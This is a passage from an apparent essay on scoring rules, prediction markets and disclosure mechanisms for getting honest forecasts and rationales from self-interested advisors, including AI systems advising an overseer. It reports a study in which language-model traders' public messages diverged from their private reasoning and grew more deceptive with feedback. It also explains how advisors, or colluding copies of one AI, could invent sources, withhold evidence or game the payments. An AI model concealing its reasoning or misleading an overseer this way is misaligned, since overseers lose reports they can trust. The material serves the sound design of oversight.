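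An advisor may also have more evidence than the overseer can read. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the *k* most favourable. The buyer then assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. Suppose a company has ten independent scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and shows the best three, which are 95, 90 and 80. The other seven lie between 0 and 80 and can be expected to average 40, so the best estimate of the average of all ten is 54.5. An overseer who averaged only the three scores shown would get 88.3. The correction works only if the overseer knows that there were ten scores.

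### Whether people are sceptical enough

All of these calculations assume that the overseer draws the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game where one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and the other had to act with or without it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Their stated expectations of how the other player would act were accurate on average, and were strongly related to how much they withheld.

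Many of the receiving players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players correctly expected this lack of scepticism, so keeping quiet was not a mistake.

In an example game, a player's score is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. In theory, every player with a score of 2 or more reports it, so silence means the score is 1. But if the receiver instead guesses 2.5 after silence, players with a 1 or a 2 both gain by staying silent. Their average score is 1.5, so the guess is a full point too high.

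Feedback helps because it shows the receiver the scores that the sender did not disclose. An overseer can reproduce this by checking a sample of cases in which the advisor offered no evidence and recording the findings. The experiment tested people, so a language model that judges evidence for an overseer would need to be tested separately.

### Several advisors with different interests

An overseer who isn't sceptical can sometimes rely on competition instead. Suppose a rival shipping company has a copy of the certificate and wants the manufacturer's estimate to be low. A manufacturer that naively estimates 50 when neither company shows it the certificate will still learn the score, because the first company shows any score above 50 and the rival shows any score below it.

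In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that competition between advisors may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the advisors want. If the decision-maker lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition is not enough in general, but it can make up for the shortfall when the advisors' interests are sufficiently opposed or when the decision-maker is trying to advance the advisors' own welfare. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition for full disclosure as having, for every possible state of the world, some advisor who wants that state known. A second advisor with the same interests doesn't help, since both would hide the same evidence.

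The rival in this example holds the same certificate. Competition does much less to encourage disclosure when each advisor has its own evidence. Kartik and colleagues analyse two advisors whose evidence is independent given the true answer to a yes-or-no question, where each wants to raise or lower the probability the overseer assigns to "yes". If disclosure costs nothing, each advisor withholds exactly what it would have withheld alone, whether the two have the same interests or opposite ones. Each wants its evidence, or its silence, to move the overseer's probability as far as possible in its preferred direction, and the other's report doesn't change which choice does that. The overseer still benefits from having a second source.

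If disclosure is costly, adding a second advisor makes the first disclose less. An advisor that is only just willing to disclose believes the truth is more favorable to it than what the overseer would infer from silence. It expects the second advisor's report to move the overseer towards the truth, so silence would hurt it less and it has less reason to disclose. Kartik and colleagues show that the overseer can be worse off with two advisors than with one, even if the two want opposite things. If concealment is penalized instead, an advisor that is undecided about disclosing benefits from silence, because the overseer would infer something more favorable to it than the truth. The second advisor's report could correct that inference, so each advisor discloses more.

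### When the overseer can't check the claims

Without checkable evidence, most of this disclosure disappears. If the company can only state its score and always wants a higher estimate, the manufacturer learns nothing, because every company would make whichever statement raised the estimate most. Economists call statements *cheap talk* when they can't be checked and don't directly affect the speaker's payoff.

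Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the standard analysis, shows that cheap talk can carry some information if the advisor's interests are close to the overseer's. Suppose the company wants an estimate ten points above its true score and dislikes errors in either direction equally. It can credibly reveal only whether its score is below or above 30. The manufacturer estimates 15 in the first case and 65 in the second. A company with a score of exactly 30 wants an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. Finer categories wouldn't be credible because companies would claim to be in the next one up. If the company wants an exaggeration of 25 points or more, it can't credibly reveal anything.

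An advisor with a checkable certificate reveals far more than one whose claims cannot be checked, even though its interests are further from the overseer's. A company that always wants a higher estimate, and has a 25% chance of having no certificate, still shows every score above 33.3. An overseer facing a biased advisor may therefore gain more from making evidence checkable than from finding an advisor with a slightly smaller bias.

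### Deducting the advisor's stake from its pay

An overseer can also try to cancel the advisor's stake. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in a park but will move it to a banquet hall if rain is too likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor uses the hall.

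Suppose the kickback is $20, the mayor moves indoors at a 40% chance of rain, and the forecaster's pay follows the quadratic score at $100 a point. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% loses only $1 on average by reporting 40%, and gains $20. Even a forecaster who is certain it won't rain loses only $16, which is still less than the kickback. Raising the pay per point helps, but a forecaster whose true belief is just below 40% can always report 40% and lose almost nothing.

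Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster an ordinary proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. Here, the mayor deducts $20 whenever the ceremony moves indoors. The deduction cancels the kickback, so only the score influences the report. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for a forecaster with a known stake has this form.

The forecaster might still refuse to take part and hope that the mayor chooses the hall anyway. To prevent this, the overseer has to guarantee that an honest forecaster does at least as well as it would under its favourite decision. The cheapest rule that always achieves this pays $20 when the ceremony stays outdoors and nothing when it moves indoors. Under this rule, honesty is optimal but other reports can do equally well, so the overseer needs to add an accuracy score to give the forecaster a reason to prefer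 honesty. The cost grows with the conflict of interest, so the overseer would do better to consult someone whose stake is small or matches its own.

The overseer must know how much the advisor benefits from each decision under each outcome, in the same units as the payment. If the mayor knows each benefit only to within a $5 range, the forecaster can gain up to $10 by misreporting, or up to $5 if the mayor uses the same position in every range, such as the midpoint. If the score pays $100 a point, the forecaster could shift the forecast by as much as 22 percentage points for a $5 gain. The overseer can limit the damage by making the score steeper near the 40% threshold, because a false report does harm only if it changes the decision. For an AI advisor, the overseer would need to know what the system prefers and how strongly, which may be harder to establish than a kickback.

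The forecaster doesn't need to know the 40% threshold, so the mayor can keep it secret. The mayor can announce the score and promise to deduct the benefit of whichever decision follows, as long as the forecaster can later confirm what that decision was.

A compensation rule removes the advisor's reason to hide evidence but doesn't give it a reason to reveal any, because the advisor is then in the same position as any other advisor paid for accuracy.

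### Giving the advisor a share of the result

The mayor's decision doesn't affect the weather. But often the outcome does depend on the decision, and the overseer never sees what the rejected options would have produced. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an overseer who asks an expert which action to take and what will happen, follows the recommendation, and pays the expert according to the result.

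Rewarding accuracy here can lead the expert to recommend a bad action because its outcome is easier to predict. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. Under a version of the quadratic score in which a perfect forecast earns 1, an honest forecast for the best action earns only 0.25 on average, so the expert recommends the bad action.

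Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the overseer always follows the recommendation, a payment rule that never rewards bad recommendations can make honesty strictly profitable while paying the expert very little. The rule can elicit the best action, its expected value to the overseer, and a prediction of any evidence the overseer will see privately. It can't also reward the expert for revealing how risky the action is or how likely a particular outcome is. An overseer who sometimes chooses at random can elicit more, but will sometimes take a bad action.

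All the rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the overseer's project. Suppose a share pays $1 for every $1,000 of profit, and the price starts at zero and rises steadily by $1 per share. An expert who expects the best plan to earn $8,000 buys eight shares, which cost $32 and return $64 on average, for an expected gain of $32. Recommending a plan expected to earn $5,000 would bring an expected gain of only $12.50, so the expert recommends the better plan, and the number of shares it buys reveals the expected profit.

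The overseer must be able to measure how well the project went, but doesn't need to know the probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the expert has no other stake. A $20 kickback for the worse plan would raise the expert's gain from recommending it to $32.50, just above the $32 from honest advice. Doubling the payout and price of every share would make honest advice more profitable again, with a gain of $64 compared with $45 for recommending the worse plan. So the overseer needs to know only an upper limit on the expert's stake, whereas a compensation rule requires knowing the exact stake. A large enough stake could still lead the expert to recommend the worse of two plans of nearly equal value, but the overseer would lose little.

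Shares can also give advisors a reason to reveal evidence that the overseer needs to choose well. In the earlier example, where two advisors' private coins together determine whether the parts arrive, the manufacturer might have to decide whether to order replacements, with the right choice worth $10,000 more than the wrong one. Without both coins it can only guess, so seeing them adds $5,000 on average. If each advisor owns 1% of the profit, each gains $50 when both reveal their coins. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a general scheme in which each expert submits its evidence along with a recommendation for every combination of evidence the others might have. Honest reporting is always an equilibrium. But one coin is useless without the other, so an advisor who expects the other to stay silent loses nothing by also staying silent.

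If experts share in the project's profits, the overseer also can't let them bet against it by selling shares short, as traders do in an ordinary market. An expert who gains when the project fails has a reason to recommend a bad plan.

The overseer also cannot pay experts according to how much their evidence changes its mind. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if two pieces of evidence give an expert the same expectations about the project's value and about the other experts' evidence, both must earn the same expected pay, even if one overturns the decision and the other changes nothing. The result applies when the other experts' evidence leaves every possibility open, and special cases can allow more variation in pay. Outside those cases, they suggest setting each expert's pay or number of shares by what the overseer would have paid in advance to learn what that expert knows. That rewards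 experts for getting access to useful evidence, but the overseer must judge its usefulness before seeing it.

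## Paying an advisor for improving the overseer's forecast

An ordinary accuracy score depends only on the advisor's own forecast, so the advisor earns nothing extra by attaching evidence. The overseer can instead pay the advisor for how much the report improves the overseer's own forecast. Evidence can then raise the advisor's pay, because it can change what the overseer believes. The formula for this payment comes from prediction markets.

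### Market scoring rules

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) aims to combine the strengths of scoring rules and betting markets. Scoring rules work well with one advisor, but several advisors usually give different forecasts, which the overseer has to merge. A betting market produces a single price, but every bet needs someone to take the other side. If one person knows something about a shipment and the others are aware that they themselves know nothing, nobody will bet against that person.

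A *market scoring rule* keeps one current forecast, which anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced. With the log score, the pay is

*a* × (ln *new* − ln *old*)

where *new* and *old* are the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to what actually happened. The number *a* is the *liquidity parameter*, which sets how much money is at stake. Advisors can't alter the previous forecast, so they do best by making the new one honest, just as under an ordinary log score. Those who agree with the current forecast leave it alone and earn nothing, and those who disagree expect a profit.

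Suppose the manufacturer starts the forecast at 0.5 and sets *a* at $100, and three advisors change it in turn.

| Change to the forecast | Pay if the parts arrive | Pay if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | +$47.00 | −$91.63 |
| 0.8 to 0.6 | −$28.77 | +$69.31 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | +$40.55 | −$138.63 |
| Total | +$58.78 | −$160.94 |

The manufacturer's total bill depends only on the first and last forecasts, because the intermediate ones cancel out. If the first forecast is 0.5, the bill is at most $69.31 (100 × ln 2), however many advisors there are. The manufacturer pays that maximum when the last forecast is certain and correct.

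*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) gives a general bound on the overseer's expected total payment. If the overseer starts from its own honest probabilities, it expects to pay at most *a* times their entropy, which is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the possible outcomes. For example, an overseer who starts at 0.1 expects to pay at most $32.51, but actually pays $230.26 if the advisors become certain of the unlikely event and it happens. Advisors also have to deposit their possible losses in advance, so the first advisor in the table needs $91.63.

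The same scheme can run as a market in which an automatic dealer raises the price as the advisor buys shares. Each share is worth $1 if the parts arrive. Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 is equivalent to buying 138.63 shares for $91.63.

### Evidence in an ordinary market scoring rule

A market scoring rule pays traders for changing the forecast, so they still have no reason to explain their trades. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 1,772 such markets with language models as traders. Each market had three traders, whose private clues together settled a yes-or-no question. In some markets the traders could also post public messages.

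The messages made no significant difference to accuracy. They could add little in the two easier kinds of market, where the median final price already gave the right answer a probability of almost 1. But in the hardest kind the median was 0.5, and three plain statements of the clues would have settled the question. A later set of 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in the three easier kinds, but not in the hardest.

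Galanis also compared the public messages with the traders' private notes. In 99% of markets, the public messages were on average much shorter and differed in content from the private reasoning. Length is a crude measure of concealment, since a short message can still reveal a clue. Galanis also had an AI rate how much each message revealed about the trader's clue. Deception by this measure increased when traders learned how earlier markets had turned out.

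An overseer can also ask for forecasts of the evidence itself. In the example where an event happens exactly when two private coins differ, the overseer could open forecasts on each coin as well as on the event. An advisor who has seen heads would move the forecast for "the first coin is heads" from 0.5 to 1 and earn $69.31, even though the forecast of the event stays at 0.5. Hanson shows that, under the log rule, covering every combination of a set of questions costs no more in the worst case than covering the questions separately. For the two coins, the overseer would pay at most $138.63. The method works only for evidence that the overseer thinks to ask about and can verify later.

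### Scoring the overseer's forecast instead

Srinivasan and colleagues, whose model of overlapping evidence appeared earlier, keep Hanson's formula but apply it to the *overseer's* forecasts before and after the advisor's report. If the report moves the overseer from 0.5 to 0.8, the advisor earns *a* × ln(0.8/0.5) = +0.470*a* if the parts arrive and *a* × ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916*a* if they don't. An advisor who believes the chance is 0.8 therefore expects

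0.8 × 0.470*a* − 0.2 × 0.916*a* = 0.193*a*

Suppose the overseer won't change the forecast at all without a rationale. If a rationale costs the advisor 1 to write, the advisor writes it only if *a*, the payment per point, is above 5.2. If the time to write it costs $10, the overseer has to offer about $52 a point.

The advisor wants the overseer's final forecast to match the advisor's own belief, so this payment doesn't reward persuasion for its own sake. An advisor who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to earn less by persuading the overseer to forecast 0.95 than by stopping at 0.8.

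How much an advisor gains by showing evidence depends on how far the overseer trusts a forecast without it. Suppose the overseer moves only halfway, from 0.5 to 0.65, on hearing "0.8", but moves all the way to 0.8 when also shown the port records. At $100 a point, the advisor earns $13.86 on average for the bare forecast and $19.27 for the forecast with records. Showing the records therefore adds $5.42, which would not cover $10 worth of the advisor's time.

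But an overseer who discounts forecasts also encourages exaggeration. If the overseer starts at 0.5 and always moves halfway to the advisor's forecast, an advisor who believes 0.8 does best by claiming certainty, which brings the overseer to 0.75. The advisor will forecast honestly only if the overseer fully adopts its forecast, but then the advisor no longer has a reason to show evidence.

### The deliberation mechanism

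Srinivasan and colleagues try to get both honest forecasts and rationales with a scheme they call the deliberation mechanism. It adds a third party. Suppose the manufacturer is too busy to read rationales and hires a purchasing manager to do it. The manager is now the overseer, and the manufacturer pays both the manager and the advisors. The mechanism works as follows:

1. Advisors arrive one at a time, and each reports only once.
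2. A new advisor sees all earlier reports and the manager's forecast after each one, and combines these with its own evidence.
3. The advisor states a forecast and decides whether to spend *c* on writing a rationale. It may lie in either.
4. The manager reads the report and gives the manufacturer an updated forecast.
5. Once the outcome is known, the manufacturer pays each advisor *a* times the change in the manager's log score at that advisor's step. The manager receives, for every step, the log score of the current forecast minus that of the starting forecast.

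The manager's pay is a sum of log scores, so the manager does best by reporting honestly at every step. The manager is assumed to have no evidence of their own, and each advisor has taken all the earlier reports into account. So if the advisors are honest, the manager can do no better than copy the latest advisor's forecast.

Under this payment rule, an advisor whom the manager trusts has no financial incentive to write a rationale. It moves the forecast to 0.8 with or without one, so at $100 a point it expects to be paid $19.27 either way. Writing the rationale costs it $10, which leaves $9.27. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the advisor does strictly better without a rationale whenever writing one costs anything and the manager reports honestly.

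The manager would prefer to have the rationales. They let later advisors see which evidence is new, so later forecasts are more accurate, and the manager's pay depends on that accuracy. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that rationales raise the manager's expected score whenever the advisors' evidence partly overlaps. (For the first advisor there is nothing to compare, so the gain starts with the second.)

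Their solution is for the manager to promise to ignore any forecast that comes without a rationale. In that case the manager repeats the previous forecast, and the advisor earns nothing. If the manufacturer sets *a* high enough to cover the cost of writing a rationale, there is an equilibrium in which every advisor reports an honest forecast with an honest rationale, and the manager believes them. An advisor who shades their forecast moves the manager's to the wrong number and earns less on average.

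### How high the payment has to be

The payment needed per point of improvement rises steeply as advisors add less. In the earlier example of five advisors with half-overlapping evidence, where new evidence runs out quickly (strength 1, overlap 0.5, *α* = 1, starting probability 0.5), the first advisor can expect to improve the manager's score by 0.201 points, the second by 0.074 and the fifth by only 0.007. To cover the $10 cost of a rationale, the manufacturer has to offer about $50 a point to the first, $135 to the second and nearly $1,400 to the fifth. If each later advisor brings as much new evidence as the second (*α* near 0), the fifth needs only about $230 a point.

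If *a* rises from one advisor to the next, the payments no longer cancel, so the bill has no fixed limit. Anyone who controls two advisors can also profit without telling the manufacturer anything new. The first could argue the forecast down from 0.5 to 0.1 at $50 a point, and the second could argue it back up to 0.5 at $135. Together they gain $137 if the parts arrive and lose $50 if they don't, for an average profit of $43. An overseer who consults several copies of one AI system should keep *a* constant, or at least never let it rise.

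The equilibrium argument also has a gap. Its condition on *a* uses the advisor's *average* gain over all the evidence it might have had, but the advisor decides whether to write after seeing its evidence. At $100 a point and a starting forecast of 0.5, a rationale that costs $10 to write is worthwhile only if the evidence moves the forecast above about 0.72 or below 0.28. An advisor with weaker evidence would rather skip the rationale and be ignored. A higher *a* narrows the range between these thresholds but can't eliminate it while writing costs anything.

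An advisor earns nothing for evidence that doesn't move the forecast, however high the rate of pay. With the two private coins, the first advisor can reveal heads and give a perfect rationale, but the forecast stays at 0.5 and the advisor earns nothing. The second advisor then reveals the other coin, moves the forecast to certainty and earns $69.31.

### Incomplete and invented rationales

Under this mechanism, an advisor earns less if it leaves evidence out of its forecast, but not if it leaves evidence out of its rationale and keeps the forecast unchanged. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the equilibrium strictly truthful for forecasts, meaning that lying reduces the advisor's earnings, but only *weakly truthful* for rationales, meaning that lying doesn't increase them.

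The manager ignores a rationale that doesn't support the stated forecast, but a rationale can support the forecast without being true or complete. An advisor who reached a forecast of 0.8 by reading the port records could claim to have telephoned the ship's captain. The manager would still move to 0.8, and the advisor would earn the same amount.

The next advisor bears the loss. Suppose the second advisor has read the same port records and nothing else. The first advisor's rationale mentions only a phone call, so the second takes it for independent evidence and counts the records twice. The manager ends up with a forecast of 0.94 when the correct probability is still 0.8. This lowers the manager's expected score by 0.115 points. At $100 a point, the second advisor loses $11.47 on average for having trusted the first, who loses nothing.

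Weak truthfulness is fragile because it depends on every rationale having the same cost *c* in the model. In practice, a full account of the evidence takes longer than a thin one, and inventing a source may take less time than documenting a real one. Once cost depends on content, the advisor is no longer indifferent and prefers the lowest-cost rationale the manager will accept. Checkable evidence would rule out the invented phone call, but it wouldn't stop an advisor from showing one document out of five and overstating how much it proves.

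### A share in later scores

To fix this, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also giving each advisor a suitably scaled share of the manager's *future* log scores. If the first advisor in the example held a 10% share at $100 a point, inventing the phone call would cost it $1.15. They argue that only the true rationale lets later advisors combine the evidence efficiently, so an advisor would earn less by giving any other.

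The idea seems right, but the paper states it in one sentence, without a theorem or proof, and doesn't specify the size of the share. A 10% share of the final score would give the first coin-holder $6.93 for revealing heads, which is less than the $10 cost of a rationale, so the share would need to be about 15%.

Even a large share can't make honesty strictly better in every case. The last advisor has no later scores to share in, so the share gives it no reason to be honest about its rationale unless nobody knows who will be last. And if no later advisor has read the port records, nobody double-counts them, and the first advisor loses nothing by falsely crediting the captain. The share penalizes only errors that mislead a later advisor. That may be enough for an accurate final forecast, but an overseer who wants the evidence for another reason, such as justifying a decision to the shipping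 company, would still have a false record.

### Whether the overseer will really ignore a bare forecast

The equilibrium assumes that the manager keeps the promise to ignore unexplained forecasts, but the manager's own pay creates an incentive to break it. A manager who hears a credible but unexplained "0.8" and still reports 0.5 loses 0.193 points at that step. An advisor who expects the manager to use the forecast anyway can safely skip the rationale.

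A manager might keep the promise so that later advisors keep giving rationales, but in a short panel those rationales may not be worth enough. In the five-advisor example, accepting the first advisor's bare forecast immediately raises the manager's expected score by 0.20 points. When *α* is 1, having rationales from everyone raises it by only 0.12 points in total over all five steps, so the manager would do better to accept the bare forecast even if no later advisor wrote a rationale. When *α* is near 0, the rationales are worth up to 0.32 points, and refusing can make sense. When *α* is 1, refusing would make sense only with at least eight advisors.

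Keeping the promise also has a drawback. Hossain and colleagues point out that some people can't explain their reasons well, and that others have no new evidence but draw a different conclusion from what is already on record. Their market therefore accepts forecasts without evidence. Under the deliberation mechanism, a doctor who has a sound impression of a patient but can't put it into words has no influence on the overseer's reported forecast at that step. Some of the information may survive, because later advisors can see the doctor's bare forecast and use it in their own reports.

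The manufacturer could avoid much of this by writing the rule into the advisors' contracts. If it can see whether a report includes a rationale, it can pay nothing for reports without one, and the manager can still learn from those reports instead of pretending not to know what they say. The manager would still have to judge whether a rationale is real, since an advisor could add a line of filler to get paid.

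### Merging roles and dividing the work

Srinivasan and colleagues also describe a simpler version in which the manufacturer reads the rationales itself. The manufacturer must then promise to leave its recorded forecast unchanged when there is no rationale and to record its honest forecast when there is one.

Merging the roles reverses which promise is hard to keep. The manufacturer can easily keep the first, because nobody scores it and it can privately believe 0.8 while recording 0.5. The second becomes hard because a manufacturer who reads the port records, believes them and records no change saves an expected $19.27. A separate manager with a log score has no such incentive. An outside check on the recorded forecast is therefore worth having when the overseer pays with its own money.

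When there are too many rationales for one overseer to read, the mechanism can be arranged as a tree. Small groups of advisors report to local overseers, who each pass a combined forecast and rationale up to the next level. With 100 advisors in groups of ten, the final overseer reads ten summaries. Overseers at every level ignore forecasts without rationales, and proper scoring keeps forecasts strictly truthful throughout. But a local overseer, like an advisor, can leave out an awkward piece of evidence without losing pay, as long as its forecast still reflects that evidence.

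### Language models as overseers

Srinivasan and colleagues consider language models well suited to the manager's job. A model can read long rationales, needs no payment, and can keep a running summary of the evidence for later advisors. Its operator can also solve the commitment problem by having software discard any report without a rationale before the model sees it. The log score no longer serves to keep the overseer honest when it is a model, but the advisors' pay still depends on how well the model reads their rationales.

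*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li et al., 2024) trained a model with a closely related reward. Llama 2 7B, a small model released in 2023, wrote a paragraph on a topic. A second model read the paragraph and gave probabilities for the answers to a related trivia question. The reward was the log of the probability this reader assigned to the correct answer. That measures the reader's final score rather than its improvement, but the reader's starting score on a given question is fixed, so the same paragraph would get the highest reward either way. A further penalty kept the writer close to its original style, to limit how far it could exploit the reader's quirks.

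Readers of the trained model's paragraphs, including humans, gave much better calibrated probabilities than readers of paragraphs from a model trained only to be factual, and were at least about as accurate. The improvement also held on science questions that the training hadn't covered.

But the paragraphs helped mainly by stating how confident the writer was. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model gives 75% confidence that he worked for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren and 50% that he designed cars for others, but it cites no evidence for either figure. Band and colleagues had first taught the model this style by example, so the reward alone didn't produce it. But the reward didn't discourage it either, because the researchers told readers to set aside their own knowledge and rely on the text. A reader who trusts the writer needs only a stated probability, which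 is also why a trusted advisor in the deliberation mechanism writes no rationale.

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write reasoning that improved its own prediction of the next word, using the change in log score as the reward. The same model wrote and read the reasoning, and no information was private.

Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment and list one as future work. Since then, no published study appears to have tested the full mechanism, in which advisors hold private evidence, earn money from the change in an overseer's forecast, and lose that money if they don't explain themselves. The traders in Galanis's study earned money from their own trades, so their reticence shows what happens without such a payment.

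Schneider and Schramm did not pay their models, but their result gives a rough idea of what advisors might earn for rationales. Their mixed panels gained 0.02 points by exchanging forecasts and reasoning, which at $100 a point would be worth $2 per question, split among three advisors. That would easily cover the cost of a few paragraphs from a language model, but not $10 worth of a person's time.

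## Stopping advisors from delaying or withholding evidence

The deliberation mechanism gives each advisor one turn, in an order the advisors don't choose. Many other schemes let advisors choose when to reveal evidence. A forecasting market may stay open for weeks, and an overseer may consult the same AI advisor several times about one question. An advisor may then earn more by holding evidence back until others have spoken, even if a proper scoring rule rewards every report and nobody can fake evidence.

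### The Alice-Bob-Alice game

In the standard model of this problem, Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again. With each report, the advisor earns the change it makes to the log score of the current forecast. Bob does best to reveal what he knows because he has only one turn, and Alice does best to do the same on her last turn. The open question is what she does on her first turn.

In the two-coin example, the event happens exactly when the two private coins differ. At $100 a point, the advisor who shows a coin first earns nothing and the one who shows second earns $69.31, as in the deliberation mechanism. But Alice can now choose when to show her coin. If she waits until Bob has shown his, she earns the $69.31 and he earns nothing.

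Bob is indifferent between showing his coin and hiding it. If showing it costs him even a dollar, he will hide it, Alice's coin will then be worthless too, and the overseer will never learn the answer. One advisor's delay can therefore lead another to withhold evidence.

The total pay depends only on the first and last forecasts, so Alice and Bob are dividing a fixed sum. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, proves that Alice earns the most when her first report leaves Bob the least to earn. She should reveal her evidence at once if it makes his less valuable, and wait if it makes his more valuable.

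| Evidence | Alice shows hers first | Alice waits for Bob | Separate values ÷ joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair coins; the event is that they differ | Alice $0, Bob $69.31 | Alice $69.31, Bob $0 | 0 |
| Two fair coins; the event is that both are heads | Alice $21.58, Bob $34.66 | Alice $34.66, Bob $21.58 | 0.77 |
| Two readings, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors | Alice $19.27, Bob $12.65 | Alice $12.65, Bob $19.27 | 1.21 |

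The last column shows a measure from *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010). It is the total the two advisors would earn if each reported alone from the starting forecast, divided by what they earn together. A value below 1 means their pieces of evidence are complements, which gives Alice a reason to wait. A value above 1 means they are substitutes, which gives her a reason to hurry. Before paying anyone, a designer who can estimate these values from past cases can check whether advisors would have a reason to wait.

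### Bluffing

If the advisors report only forecasts, Alice can lie as well as wait. Suppose the event is that both coins land heads, and Alice sees tails, so she knows the event won't happen. An honest report moves the forecast from 0.25 to 0 and earns her $28.77. If she instead reports 0.5, as though she had seen heads, she loses $40.55 on that turn. But if Bob trusts her and has seen heads, he will then move the forecast to 1, and under the log score Alice's profit from correcting him has no limit.

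Bob therefore can't trust her completely. Chen and colleagues work out an equilibrium for a version in which Alice must either report honestly or bluff by pretending to have heads. With fair coins, Alice bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. When Bob has heads and Alice reports 0.5, he moves the forecast only to 0.75. Alice then earns $28.77 on average whether she bluffs or reports honestly.

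Requiring Alice to show her coin stops her from bluffing but not from delaying. She earns $34.66 on average by waiting silently and then showing the coin, which is more than she gets in the bluffing equilibrium.

### When advisors hurry and when they wait

Chen and colleagues prove results for two kinds of evidence under the log rule. In the first kind, the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Their example is a batch of products made from either good or poor materials, where each buyer knows only whether their own item broke in the first month. With this kind of evidence, reporting honestly at the first opportunity is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium when the number of turns is fixed and every possible observation leads to a different forecast.

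In the second case, the pieces of evidence are independent before anyone knows the outcome, like votes that together decide an election. If each piece matters whatever the others turn out to be, reporting honestly right away is not an equilibrium once any advisor has two turns. If there is no fixed last turn, no equilibrium reveals all the evidence in a finite number of reports.

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) extends this to other scoring rules and other kinds of evidence. Advisors rush to reveal their evidence in every equilibrium if the pieces are substitutes, and they all delay as long as they can if the pieces are complements. Both results use strict definitions of substitutes and complements, which must also hold when advisors disclose only part of their evidence or deliberately blur it. If the evidence doesn't meet that definition of substitutes, there is some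 order of turns for which immediate honest disclosure is not an equilibrium.

These theorems also require every combination of evidence to produce a different forecast. The example in which the coins must differ doesn't meet this requirement, because two heads and two tails both lead to a forecast of 0. Kong and Schoenebeck cover that case by having advisors reveal the evidence itself. They prove that when the pieces of evidence are independent, as the coins are, it is an equilibrium for Bob to reveal his on the second turn and Alice hers on the third.

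The same incentives appear outside markets. Chen and Waggoner apply their analysis to a question-and-answer forum where each person posts once and the prize goes to the person whose post raises the asker's knowledge above a secret, random threshold. A poster's chance of winning is proportional to how much the post adds to the asker's knowledge, so people with complementary information do best to post last.

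Most real evidence is neither independent nor independent given the outcome, and much less is known about this case. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) notes that equilibria have been hard to describe even for three turns. It shows that a designer can closely approximate one by computing the disclosure policy Alice would choose if she had to commit to it in advance.

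Ban solves the case where advisors estimate a quantity, such as a company's earnings, with normally distributed errors. Suppose the two advisors are equally precise and share no known starting estimate. Under the log rule, Alice reports honestly at once unless their errors have a correlation below −0.5 or are perfectly correlated. Under the quadratic rule she never does, because a large enough lie always benefits her. An overseer who expects repeated reports on a quantity therefore has a reason to prefer the log rule. But changing the rule can't solve the problem in general. Chen and Waggoner looked for a way to design a scoring rule that turns any given evidence into substitutes, and their general results are negative.

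### Why an accurate closing forecast may come too late

Delayed evidence can still come out eventually. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) studies markets in which traders can bluff or wait. For a broad class of bets called separable, the price in every equilibrium approaches the value implied by all the traders' pooled information as trading nears its close. The result applies to trading under Hanson's market scoring rule.

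A bet that pays out in exactly one possible situation is separable, so a market on "both coins are heads" ends with the right answer. A market on "the coins differ" may not reach the right answer, because traders who report only forecasts can keep reporting 0.5 until the market closes.

Later work narrows the guarantee. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) points out that a small change in what the traders privately know can make a separable bet inseparable. It finds that nearly all bets would aggregate information if traders could buy more information cheaply enough in every period. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2019) shows in theory and in an experiment that separable bets can fail to aggregate information when traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike unknown odds. The starting price,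 which the overseer sets without any information, then affects how much information the market aggregates.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the closing forecast. In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013) study the case where evidence is independent and the order of turns is known. They show that in every equilibrium, each advisor waits until the advisor who finishes just before them has taken their last turn. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol report on one day each, in that order, and then go round again. The forecast may not move for the first three days, with Alice revealing her evidence on day four, Bob on day five and Carol on day six. A manufacturer who paid for this market but has to order replacement parts by day three would learn nothing from it in time, even though the final forecast is excellent.

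If advisors choose when to report, Gao and colleagues expect them to wait for the last available slots. With three advisors and thirty daily slots, the advisors could reveal nothing for the first 27 days. The outcome at the end would then depend on how the scheme handles simultaneous reports.

Gao and colleagues cite some evidence that people behave this way. In laboratory markets run by Jian and Sami, participants' behaviour matched the theory when they knew the order of turns in advance.

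An overseer with one decision to make can close the market just before deciding. This leaves little time to check last-minute evidence, and the approach doesn't help an overseer who has to act continually, such as an operator watching a machine for faults.

### Limiting each advisor to one turn

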